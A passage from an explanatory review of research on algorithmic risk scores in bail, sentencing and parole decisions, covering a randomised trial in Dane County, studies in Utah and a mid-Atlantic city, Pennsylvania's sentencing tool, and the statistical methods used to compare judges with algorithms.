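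Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably who beats the algorithm, so the researchers compared two groups. They put 43 judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm in a weaker group and the other 19 in a stronger group. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate in the weaker group and 1.5 points below it in the stronger group. The researchers sorted and compared the judges using the same records, which probably exaggerates the gap. The stronger group also includes judges who merely weren't clearly worse, so it is much larger than the estimated 10%.

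### What the stronger judges did differently

Stronger and weaker judges did not clearly differ in how often they overrode the recommendation, and both groups released similar shares of people at every score. Where the recommendation switched to detention, the release rate fell by 16 percentage points among the stronger judges and 13 among the weaker ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Measures of uptake or agreement would therefore show little difference between the two groups.

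The stronger and weaker judges also treated the facts used by the algorithm similarly. For example, both groups were much less likely to release people on probation or parole than the algorithm's score alone would suggest. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only these recorded facts, and the two models would have produced almost identical misconduct rates. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that private information helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

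The bail reports offer some clues about that information. Weaker judges were nine percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar local defendant, compared with three points for stronger judges, although such an address is a weak predictor of risk. Weaker judges were also slightly more likely to release people when staff had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. But only 3% of defendants lived out of state, so mistakes about addresses can't account for much. Adding the details from the reports to the researchers' model explained only about one point of the weaker group's 3.5-point disadvantage and none of the stronger group's advantage.

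If judges mostly decide from the report, and its coded contents don't explain the stronger judges' success, it isn't clear what does. These judges may draw on the full description of the alleged offence, or combine details in ways that the model didn't capture.

Another possibility is that stronger judges release people on better terms rather than predict misconduct better. Among people with the same score, they were 13 percentage points more likely than weaker judges to order supervision and nine points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions. Weaker judges were ten points more likely to set money bail. Angelova and colleagues treat these choices as further signs of how judges use private information. But if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people. The method assumes that a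 defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, so this benefit would look like better prediction.

The clearest example of a harmful reaction occurs after judges hear the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very violent felony while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gives judges almost no information about the next defendant. Yet their release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts before returning to normal. The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the extra people detained, and misconduct among those released didn't measurably fall.

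Nearly all of this effect fell on non-white defendants, whose probability of release dropped by ten percentage points. The change for white defendants was less than one point and could be due to chance. The effect was 5.6 points among weaker judges and close to zero among stronger ones, though the evidence that the two groups differ is only suggestive.

Judges' performance had no clear relationship with their experience, sex, race or party, or with whether they had a law degree or had worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were about 2.5 percentage points higher than other judges'. The difference in misconduct rates remains when the researchers account for the other characteristics, but the difference in group membership becomes too imprecise to be sure of. The researchers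 suggest that police work trains people to decide fast, but they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

The researchers also surveyed judges, and 28 answered the relevant questions. Stronger judges said that, when deciding whether to set money bail, they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. This is weak evidence because so few judges answered, and they did so more than a year after the study period.

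### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison depends entirely on the lines that the researchers extend to a release rate of 100%. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The extended lines imply that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For that to be true, the defendants whom judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9%, which is hard to believe because they had about twice as many prior arrests on average as those released.

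Judges could be choosing that badly, but the line may also end too low. The standard error on the 14.7% is one percentage point, so the rate for detained people could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. A small change would greatly affect the lottery comparison. If detained people would have behaved like released people, the lottery's misconduct rate would be 15.9%, the same as the judges' average, and the typical judge would look no worse than chance.

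The comparison with the algorithm is less fragile. Judges detained 3,784 people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. For the judges' overall misconduct rate to match what the algorithm's advice would have produced, about 27% of those people would have had to commit misconduct if released, nearly twice the rate among people whom judges released on the algorithm's advice. If they were that risky, judges who detained fewer of them should have had higher misconduct rates, but those judges' rates were not higher.

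Angelova and colleagues also ran the analysis in many other ways. The table shows the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm and worse than a lottery in some of these versions.

| Version of the analysis | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Line allowed to bend | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
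| Missed court only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
| No felony charge | 81% | 80% |

In every version in the table, at least three-quarters of judges did worse than the algorithm. The lottery figures range from 14% to 92%, so they give only weak support to the claim that most judges are no better than chance. In felony cases, where the stakes are usually highest, most judges seem to have done better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

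The other main assumption is that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. This is more reasonable here than in Virginia's sentencing courts, because the law in this city lets bail judges consider a defendant's characteristics only as signs of the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When the researchers weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

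Some judges may also have broken the rule for humane reasons, for example by releasing a risky defendant so that he could keep his job. The researchers looked for hidden aims by testing groups separately by race, age, education and charge. Those tests would detect a judge who was lenient towards all young people, but would miss leniency based on something outside the records, such as a defendant's sick parents. A judge who was lenient for humane reasons would still be failing at the task the law sets, but more training in prediction wouldn't change her decisions.

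A concern for racial equality doesn't seem to explain the results either. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the stronger group. But this link disappears when the researchers use each judge's estimated performance instead of the two groups. The data therefore don't suggest that judges were sacrificing accuracy for equality, but they only weakly support the idea that accuracy and equality go together.

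### Do the two studies conflict?

In the RAND study, judges who followed release advice more often released more people, and reoffending was no higher. In the mid-Atlantic city, how often judges overrode the algorithm had little to do with how well they chose. These findings can both be true because Anwar and colleagues compared judges who released very different numbers of people, while Angelova and colleagues removed that difference before comparing judges.

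Another consistent finding across the studies is that strict judges achieved little by detaining more people. In the mid-Atlantic city, misconduct rates among released people were about the same whether a judge released 70% of defendants or 95%. If strict judges had been detaining the riskiest people, misconduct rates among those they released should have been lower.

But the two findings on safety differ. If 16% of released people commit misconduct whatever the release rate, a judge who releases 95 of 100 people will see about 15 cases of misconduct, and one who releases 70 will see about 11. The RAND finding is stronger because the groups of judges had the same recidivism rate among all the defendants assigned to them, not only those released. The studies may differ because they measured reoffending differently or because the courts' defendants differed. A court that hopes to release many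 more people shouldn't assume that the total number of offences will stay the same.

### What a limit on overrides would do

The RAND results support making it harder for judges to detain someone whom the tool recommends releasing. A rule that discouraged all overrides would be riskier. In the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, most overrides were releases, so such a rule could have sent thousands more people to jail.

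In the mid-Atlantic city, following every recommendation would have changed the number of releases only slightly. The table compares actual outcomes per 1,000 defendants with those under two alternatives, based on Angelova and colleagues' estimates.

| Policy | Released | People who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 828 | 132 |
| Follow every recommendation | 845 | 117 |
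| Release everyone | 1,000 | 147 |

If the estimates are right, strict compliance would have meant 17 more people released and 15 fewer committing misconduct. Individual judges' decisions would have changed far more than the average suggests, because the strictest judges would have had to release many more people and the most lenient to detain more.

A ban on overrides would also block those of judges who beat the algorithm, but that loss looks small in this city. If each judge kept the same release rate but had to use the algorithm's ranking, about 24 fewer people would commit misconduct for every 1,000 released. If the 19 stronger judges were exempt, the reduction would be about 27. The difference is small because those judges heard only a fifth of the cases, and their advantage over the algorithm was smaller than the weaker judges' disadvantage.

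A limit on how many overrides each judge may make is a poor substitute for either policy. Stronger and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, so a limit would block both good and bad overrides. Requiring a supervisor's approval might not produce balanced overrides. The city's pretrial staff needed such approval to recommend departing from the algorithm, and nearly all the departures they recommended were for detention.

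Angelova and colleagues suggest more targeted remedies. Courts could tell judges to disregard race and to check what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and could give judges regular feedback on released people who went on to commit misconduct. Nobody has tested whether these steps would turn weaker judges into stronger ones. The researchers also propose adding the stronger judges' useful private information to the algorithm. They would first have to identify that information, because the details they coded from the bail reports explain almost none of those judges' advantage.

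## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of bail scores

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School and officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial that randomised which bail hearings had a risk score. They tracked defendants for two years after their hearings. The studies of New York, Kentucky, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city had relied on comparisons that courts had created for other reasons. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, although researchers had tested bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier.

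### Odd and even case numbers

Dane County includes Madison, the state capital. About 5% of its residents are Black, but according to figures campaigners cited in 2017, 48% of the people it locked up were Black. Partly because of concern about such disparities, the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment that spring, along with a local framework that turned the scores into a recommendation. The main choice at a first hearing is between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving jail. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen.

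During the trial, if a case number was even, court staff printed the scores, the criminal record used to calculate them and the recommendation, and gave copies to the judge (a court commissioner), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The software blocked printing for odd-numbered cases. A clerk assigned the numbers in order as cases arrived. The court usually announced the number at the start of the hearing, so everyone in the room could notice if a printout was missing.

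According to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), public defenders worried that an algorithm would replace judges, and the Lab had to reassure court officials that the trial wouldn't interfere with defendants' rights to due process and equal protection.

Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes. Whether or not there was a printout, the judge had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, could look up the defendant's record on a computer, and heard from both lawyers. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings.

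*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the trial's interim report, describes how Hanson read the printout. He looked first at the score for missed court and any recent missed hearings, then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor didn't always know about, and then looked at the score for new crime. He gave little attention to the violence flag. He gave the recommendation less attention than the scores because he suspected that it came from a hurried debate about community standards. The printout gave him facts as well as advice, and the trial measures the effect of the whole printout.

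Hanson called it "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. Greiner asked him what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crime or time in jail. He replied that he would be "astonished".

### Modest changes in bail, none in outcomes

Danser and colleagues found in their final report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. With a printout, judges set cash bail more often for people with higher scores, and less often for people with lower scores, than they did for similar people without one. The report illustrates the change with defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, as the invented 21-year-old arrested for theft would.

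| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

In the interim data, bail types and amounts also varied less in cases with a printout, so the tool seems to have made decisions more uniform.

None of this detectably changed outcomes, a result that Hanson had said would astonish him. Across all scores, 28% of defendants with a printout committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of those without one. The trial counted new arrests and citations as new crimes. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

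Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The interim analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,891 people, about 40% of those enrolled, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. At that size, the estimated effect on new crime has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a change of a point or two.

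### Weak predictions or weak bail

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as best guesses. The first is that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score for missed court. This may be partly because people with high scores got cash bail more often, so they may have spent less time out of jail and had fewer chances to miss court.

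The second explanation is that bail itself hardly affected behaviour. The researchers estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, say, low cash bail. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person after both decisions.

If the 5% figure is roughly right, it could explain the result on its own. At a new-crime score of 5, the printout led to cash bail for 13 more people in every 100. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13, it would stop fewer than one person in 100 from committing a new crime, and a trial of this size couldn't detect a change that small. Most of the 13 also got bail of $500 or less, which some of them could presumably pay. That may be why the number of days in jail didn't rise.

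The printout changed who got cash bail, but across all scores it had little overall effect on how many people got it. In the interim data, the judge granted 705 signature bonds in cases with a printout and 705 in cases without one, and the two groups were almost the same size.

A more accurate score might therefore have achieved little more. It would have helped the judge decide who should pay cash bail, but cash bail would still not have changed most people's behaviour. A court in this position would probably gain more by finding release conditions that work.

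### Comparing errors that nobody can count

Rates of new crime don't directly show whether judges made better decisions. A judge could jail more people who would have behaved well and release more who would behave badly, and the overall rates might still look normal despite these errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tried to measure whether the advice reduced such errors.

The study counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime after a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the court can't observe false positives, so nobody can calculate the judge's total error rate, with or without advice.

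However, a trial that shows the advice at random makes it possible to calculate the difference between the two error rates. Let G be the share of all defendants who would commit no new crime if they got a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct decision, or cash bail, which is a false positive. So

G = correct signature bonds + false positives,

and therefore

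false positives = G − correct signature bonds.

Nobody knows G. But chance decided which cases had the advice, so G should be the same in both groups, apart from luck. When we subtract one group's false positives from the other's, G cancels out:

false positives with advice − false positives without advice
= correct signature bonds without advice − correct signature bonds with advice.

The court can count everything on the last line. In the invented example below, each group has 100 defendants.

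| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 20 | 16 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 55 | 54 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 30 |
| Cash bail that was unnecessary (false positive) | G − 55 | G − 54 |
| All errors | G − 35 | G − 38 |

G could be anything from 55 to 80. If it is 60, the judge makes 25 errors without advice and 22 with it. If it is 75, the numbers are 40 and 37. Either way, the advice prevents three errors.

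The net reduction of three errors comes from four fewer false negatives (releases followed by a new crime) and one more false positive (an unnecessary cash bail). Someone who considers a false positive more than four times as bad as a false negative would prefer the judge to decide without the advice. Readers can use the method to recalculate the result with their own weight.

The calculation assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this a single-blind design and note that the assumption would fail if a judge told the defendant about the advice and this changed the defendant's behaviour. Dane County doesn't fit the assumption perfectly because, according to Greiner and colleagues, the judge ordinarily mentioned the printout when announcing the decision, with the defendant in the room.

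Supervision may be a bigger problem. In cases with a printout, pretrial staff used the supervision level it recommended, while in other cases they chose the level themselves. If this changed how people behaved after a signature bond, G would differ between the groups and wouldn't cancel exactly. The error is probably small, since the full trial found almost equal rates of new crime in the two groups.

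### The first year's cases

The interim analysis covers the first arrest of each person who entered the trial in its first year. The next table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation, using counts from an earlier draft of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). Staff worked out the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

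| Recommendation | Matched, without the printout | Matched, with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which is the net uptake.

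The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. They called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while he set it in about 25%. In most disagreements, he granted a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail. Even when he had the printout, he did this in nearly half of the cases where it recommended cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors when the judge saw the advice, either overall or within each group they examined: white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women. They present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final findings.

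We calculated the change in errors from counts that Imai and colleagues published in 2020, based on a slightly earlier version of the data. False negatives fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Correct signature bonds rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. Together, that is 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, with a margin of error of about seven either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records and other characteristics, which should narrow the margin somewhat.

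That margin is wide compared with the largest improvement the printout could plausibly have made. If the printout changed only about six decisions in every 100, it could have prevented at most about six errors per 100, and an analysis of this size could have missed even that. We therefore can't tell from the interim data whether the advice was poor or the judge followed good advice too rarely for the benefit to show.

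Imai and colleagues also reported tentative signs that the printout affected men and women differently. Signature bonds went to 79% of women without the printout and 84% with it, and to 74% of men without it and 72% with it. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### What if the algorithm decided alone?

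The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Researchers can still work out what it would have decided in each case, and they know how the person behaved if the judge granted a signature bond. But if the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would not have, they can't observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants.

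| Judge's decision | Algorithm's decision | Defendants | Behaviour after a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 55 | Known, but the decisions are the same |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20 | 5 commit a new crime, 15 don't |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 10 | Unknown |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15 | Unknown, but the decisions are the same |

When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those 70 cases don't affect the comparison. In the 20 cases where only the algorithm would set cash bail, it would avoid five false negatives but add 15 false positives. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining ten people might have committed new crimes after a signature bond, and these two extremes set the limits of the comparison.

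| Of the ten, number who would commit a new crime | Algorithm's false negatives, compared with the judge's | Algorithm's false positives, compared with the judge's | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 fewer | 5 more | No change |
| All ten | 5 more | 15 more | 20 more |

Further analysis cannot narrow this range without an extra assumption. The range is still informative, because the algorithm would produce at least five more false positives whatever the ten would have done. The range is narrower when the judge and the algorithm disagree less often in this way. Randomisation also helps narrow it, because researchers can combine evidence from cases with and without the advice.

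The real results were similar. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced clearly more false positives than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in false negatives. Among non-white defendants, total errors would also have been clearly higher. Across all defendants, the judge did clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive. The algorithm didn't do clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

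The paper's claim that the algorithm performed worse than the judge therefore rests mainly on false positives. A more lenient local framework could have produced fewer false positives from the same scores.

The same method works for any system whose decisions researchers can reconstruct from the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They gave the model the facts about each defendant that go into the Public Safety Assessment and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's. They produced substantially more false positives, both overall and in every group examined, and generally showed no clear difference in false negatives.

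This result is weak evidence of how a language model would perform in court today. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it received only a short list of facts, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments that the judge had. A different prompt might also have made it more lenient. But the comparison was made without letting a language model decide a real case, and a court could repeat it with a newer model on the same records.

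### When to show the advice

Advice that doesn't help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the rule that would reduce errors most by showing judges the recommendation for only some defendants. They considered simple rules based on the two scores and the violence flag, and excluded any rule that would switch back and forth between showing and withholding the recommendation as a score rose.

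The best rule was to show the recommendation only when the scores for missed court and new crime were both fairly high and the person had a violence flag. In the vast majority of cases, the judge would not see it. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule would lead to one fewer error in every 100 cases.

They also looked for cases in which the judge should simply follow the recommendation. The algorithm's errors can only be bounded, so they chose a case only if the algorithm would do better even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. These were again the cases of people with high scores and a violence flag, and the gain was 0.004, or four fewer errors in every 1,000 cases.

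Both gains are small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Both rules also depend on the violence flag, which Hanson mostly ignored and which predicted poorly in New Mexico and Oregon. However, the pattern partly fits the evidence from New York, where it seemed that a statistical rule would help judges most with the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants.

A court that adopted such a rule might not get even the small gain. In the trial, a missing printout meant only that the case number was odd. If staff provided printouts only for high-risk people, judges would soon learn that a missing one meant lower risk, just as Virginia's judges seem to have read a meaning into a blank box.

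*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are as transparent as the existing ones, so that courts could still see how the tool produces its recommendations.

### One judge in both groups

Jason Hanson heard most of the cases, so the trial largely measures how he responded to the printout. This means differences between judges can't explain the results, but it also makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. In Kentucky and Virginia, some judges responded strongly and others hardly at all to the same advice, so a court with more responsive judges might have had a different result.

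Hanson also told the researchers that as he became familiar with the tool, he got better at partly guessing what the scores would have been in cases without a printout. He could rarely be sure, because staff searched more databases than he did. But if some of his guesses were right and he acted on them, the tool influenced decisions in both groups, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

The trial assigned each hearing separately, so a person arrested twice could have a printout at the first hearing but not the second, and Hanson might remember it. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by using only first arrests, but Hanson could still apply what he had learned from other people's printouts.

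*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this kind of problem by simulation. It starts from the real decisions in Dane County and simulates judges whose responsiveness to a score depends on how the experiment is set up, to see how much that would distort the estimated effect. Such simulations can show how a bias might arise, but not whether Hanson's decisions were biased in that way.

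### Trials in Iowa and Utah

The Lab planned similar trials in other places. In Iowa, it was to evaluate the same tool in Polk and Linn Counties, with two years of random assignment and two years of follow-up, according to a document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics site. In May 2018, however, Republican lawmakers passed a bill to end the state's pilot of the tool immediately, and Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that the researchers were having to adjust their plans.

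The Lab's trial in four Utah counties was much larger than the one in Dane County. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data on the first arrests of 9,855 people. The Utah trial assigned each person, rather than each hearing, to a group with or without a printout, so nobody switched groups after a second arrest. Judges there make the first bail decision online from a written file, without a hearing, so defendants cannot know whether the judge saw a score.

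Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations, the opposite of the situation in Dane County.

| Recommendation and decision, as a share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

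"Release" here means the judge required no cash bail. Agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, so uptake was about six percentage points, nearly the same as in Dane County. Almost all of the change was towards leniency. When the tool recommended release, judges released 20% of people if they didn't have the printout and 28% if they did.

The published rates of new crime imply that about 16% of people without a printout and 17% of those with one committed a new crime within two years, a difference that could easily be chance. But applying the subtraction from Dane County to these figures gives about 0.8 more false negatives and 4.5 fewer false positives per 100 cases with the printout. The net reduction of between three and four errors is too large to put down to chance.

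However, the printout doesn't seem to have made judges better at distinguishing defendants who would commit new crimes from those who wouldn't. About 16% of the additional people released committed a new crime, roughly the same as the rate for all defendants, although this estimate is imprecise. Most defendants in Utah commit no new crime within two years, so almost anything that persuaded a harsh judge to release more of them would reduce errors, if wrongly detaining someone counts the same as wrongly releasing someone. In Dane County, the judge was already lenient and the printout didn't change the total number of signature bonds, so it couldn't reduce errors in this way.

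Imai and colleagues argue in the Utah paper that this way of counting errors is too narrow because it considers only what a person would do if released. They divide defendants into four types according to what would happen after each decision.

| Type | New crime if released? | New crime after cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

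Cash bail would stop "preventable" defendants from committing a new crime, while "hopeless" ones would commit one anyway. A risk score can't distinguish the two groups, because both would commit a new crime if released without cash bail. The Dane County analysis also counts cash bail as the correct decision for both, although it prevents crime only in the first group. More than a quarter of defendants there committed new crimes, so if the final report is right that bail deters only about 5% of people, most of the cash bail counted as correct would have prevented no crime.

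The researchers propose a "triage score" instead, which would estimate the chance that a person belongs to each type. Nobody has built one for a court yet, and it would need evidence on how people behave after each decision as well as on how risky they are. For the Utah data, the researchers assume that they can account for everything that influenced the judges, which is more believable than usual because they obtained the files the judges had, including the police accounts. Even with that assumption, the result depended on how much harm they assumed cash bail does. The greater the assumed harm, the more often judges did better with the printout.

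## Pennsylvania and four bail courts: why judges ignore or invoke scores

A trial can measure how much a printout changes bail decisions, but it can't explain why one judge reads it and another doesn't. To learn that, researchers have to interview judges and watch them work. But people in interviews often misjudge or misreport what influences them. In Virginia, for example, judges said they used the sentencing tool much more than their sentences suggested.

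### A label on a form

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to produce a risk tool for judges. The tool, called the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, reached the courts in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties and eight other officials about the tool, and found that almost all of the judges ignored it.

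The instrument adds up points for age, gender, criminal record, juvenile record and current offence. Someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, is meant to predict whether the person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. The judge never sees the total, only a small box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk and "NA" if the risk is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence investigation report, in which probation staff describe the person's background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

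The label can therefore affect a sentence only indirectly. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants receive the label. The judge would have ordered reports on 20 of them anyway, and she orders reports on half of the other 20 because of the label. If one in ten of those extra reports changes the sentence, the tool has changed one sentence in 100.

In practice, the tool does not seem to have led judges to order more reports. Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed regularly looked at the label, and neither could recall it ever affecting their decision to order a report. The commission's own figures showed no change in how often judges ordered them. Pruss approached 86 judges, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so those she interviewed probably paid it more attention than most.

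### Habits, compromises and a missing training course

Pruss traces the tool's failure to the organizations around the judges. One cause was how counties used pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. They could also take 60 days or more to prepare, so a low-risk person facing a short sentence might spend longer in jail waiting for one. One judge refused to hold people for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

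Another cause was that the commission responded to years of protest by gradually removing the tool's most controversial features. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Critics feared racial bias, and probation officers feared extra work. An earlier version had shown judges the person's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version hid even the risk level, so the safest and the most dangerous defendants got the same label. The changes satisfied some critics but left judges with little useful information, and several wanted to see the risk category or the calculation behind it.

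The third cause was poor communication. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the label appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss.

Researchers who test tools can miss how judges use them. A team from Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the instrument's accuracy and fairness in 2019, but it assumed in its projections that judges would order a report whenever the label suggested one.

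### Did judges distrust the algorithm?

Psychologists often attribute such behaviour to "algorithm aversion", meaning that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms because they lack confidence in them. Some sociologists think that professionals resist tools that threaten their skills or let managers monitor them. Pruss argues that neither explanation is adequate here. A small majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Four were outspoken advocates of it, yet only one of them regularly consulted this tool. A self-described "cheerleader" preferred the more detailed assessment that the county's probation staff already supplied. Most judges also followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion much more than a label does.

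The advocates are her best evidence, since distrust of algorithms can't explain why they ignored the label. She also notes that judges who doubted the tool's predictions usually said so only when she probed. This is weaker evidence, because a judge who has never noticed a label has had no reason to object to it, and might object strongly to a more prominent one. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Public distrust had also led the commission to weaken the tool before it reached the judges.

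Pruss concludes that states should abandon risk tools, which cost a lot and have shown little benefit. The evidence on this tool supports her. But Pennsylvania never gave its judges a risk level, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done with one.

### Forecasts for the parole board

Pennsylvania's parole board received much more direct information. For each case, members saw one of three forecasts (arrest for a violent crime, arrest for another crime, or no arrest) and a label for its reliability. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates this system, which Berk had helped to build after several parolees committed murders. The system uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each predict an outcome. Reliability was high if more than half the trees predicted the outcome shown and low if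 fewer than 40% did.

According to the 2017 journal version of Berk's paper, board members chose how heavily the model should weigh each kind of error. Some were sceptical at first, but its accuracy soon convinced them.

The forecasts arrived gradually in the second half of 2012, so only some were ready in time for the prisoner's hearing, which created a rough experiment. The table shows the share of prisoners paroled at their first hearing when the forecast was highly reliable.

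| Forecast | Nonviolent conviction, forecast not ready | Nonviolent conviction, forecast ready | Violent conviction, forecast not ready | Violent conviction, forecast ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Other arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

Even when the board hadn't seen the forecasts, it released people with better forecasts more often, because it already had much of the same information. Only one parole rate changed by more than three percentage points when the board had the forecasts. Among people convicted of a nonviolent crime but forecast to be arrested for a violent one, the rate fell from 54% to 39%. The forecast may have given the board new information in these cases, but Berk doesn't report how many people were in each group, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

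Overall, the board paroled 62% of people at first hearings without the forecast and 58% with it. People with violent convictions got priority for forecasts, and the board paroled them less often anyway, which could account for roughly half of the difference.

The effect on crime looks larger. Berk compared people released before and after the forecasts became routine, allowing for a steady trend. The odds of arrest under supervision within two years fell by 19% for nonviolent crimes and 34% for violent ones. His figures imply that the share of released people who were rearrested fell from about 35% to 30%.

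The forecasts seem unlikely to have caused the whole five-point fall in rearrests. In a fuller report, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, Berk and Fink (2016) modelled the board's decisions with and without forecasts and found that about 13% of predicted decisions at first hearings differed. Even that figure may be too high, because two models built from different cases will disagree somewhat by chance. If the changes were split fairly evenly between new releases and new refusals, a five-point fall would require the people newly refused to have a rearrest rate more than 40 percentage points above that of the people newly released. But in a cruder comparison by Berk, the model forecast no arrest for 37% of the people moved towards release and 30% of those moved towards refusal, a difference of only seven points.

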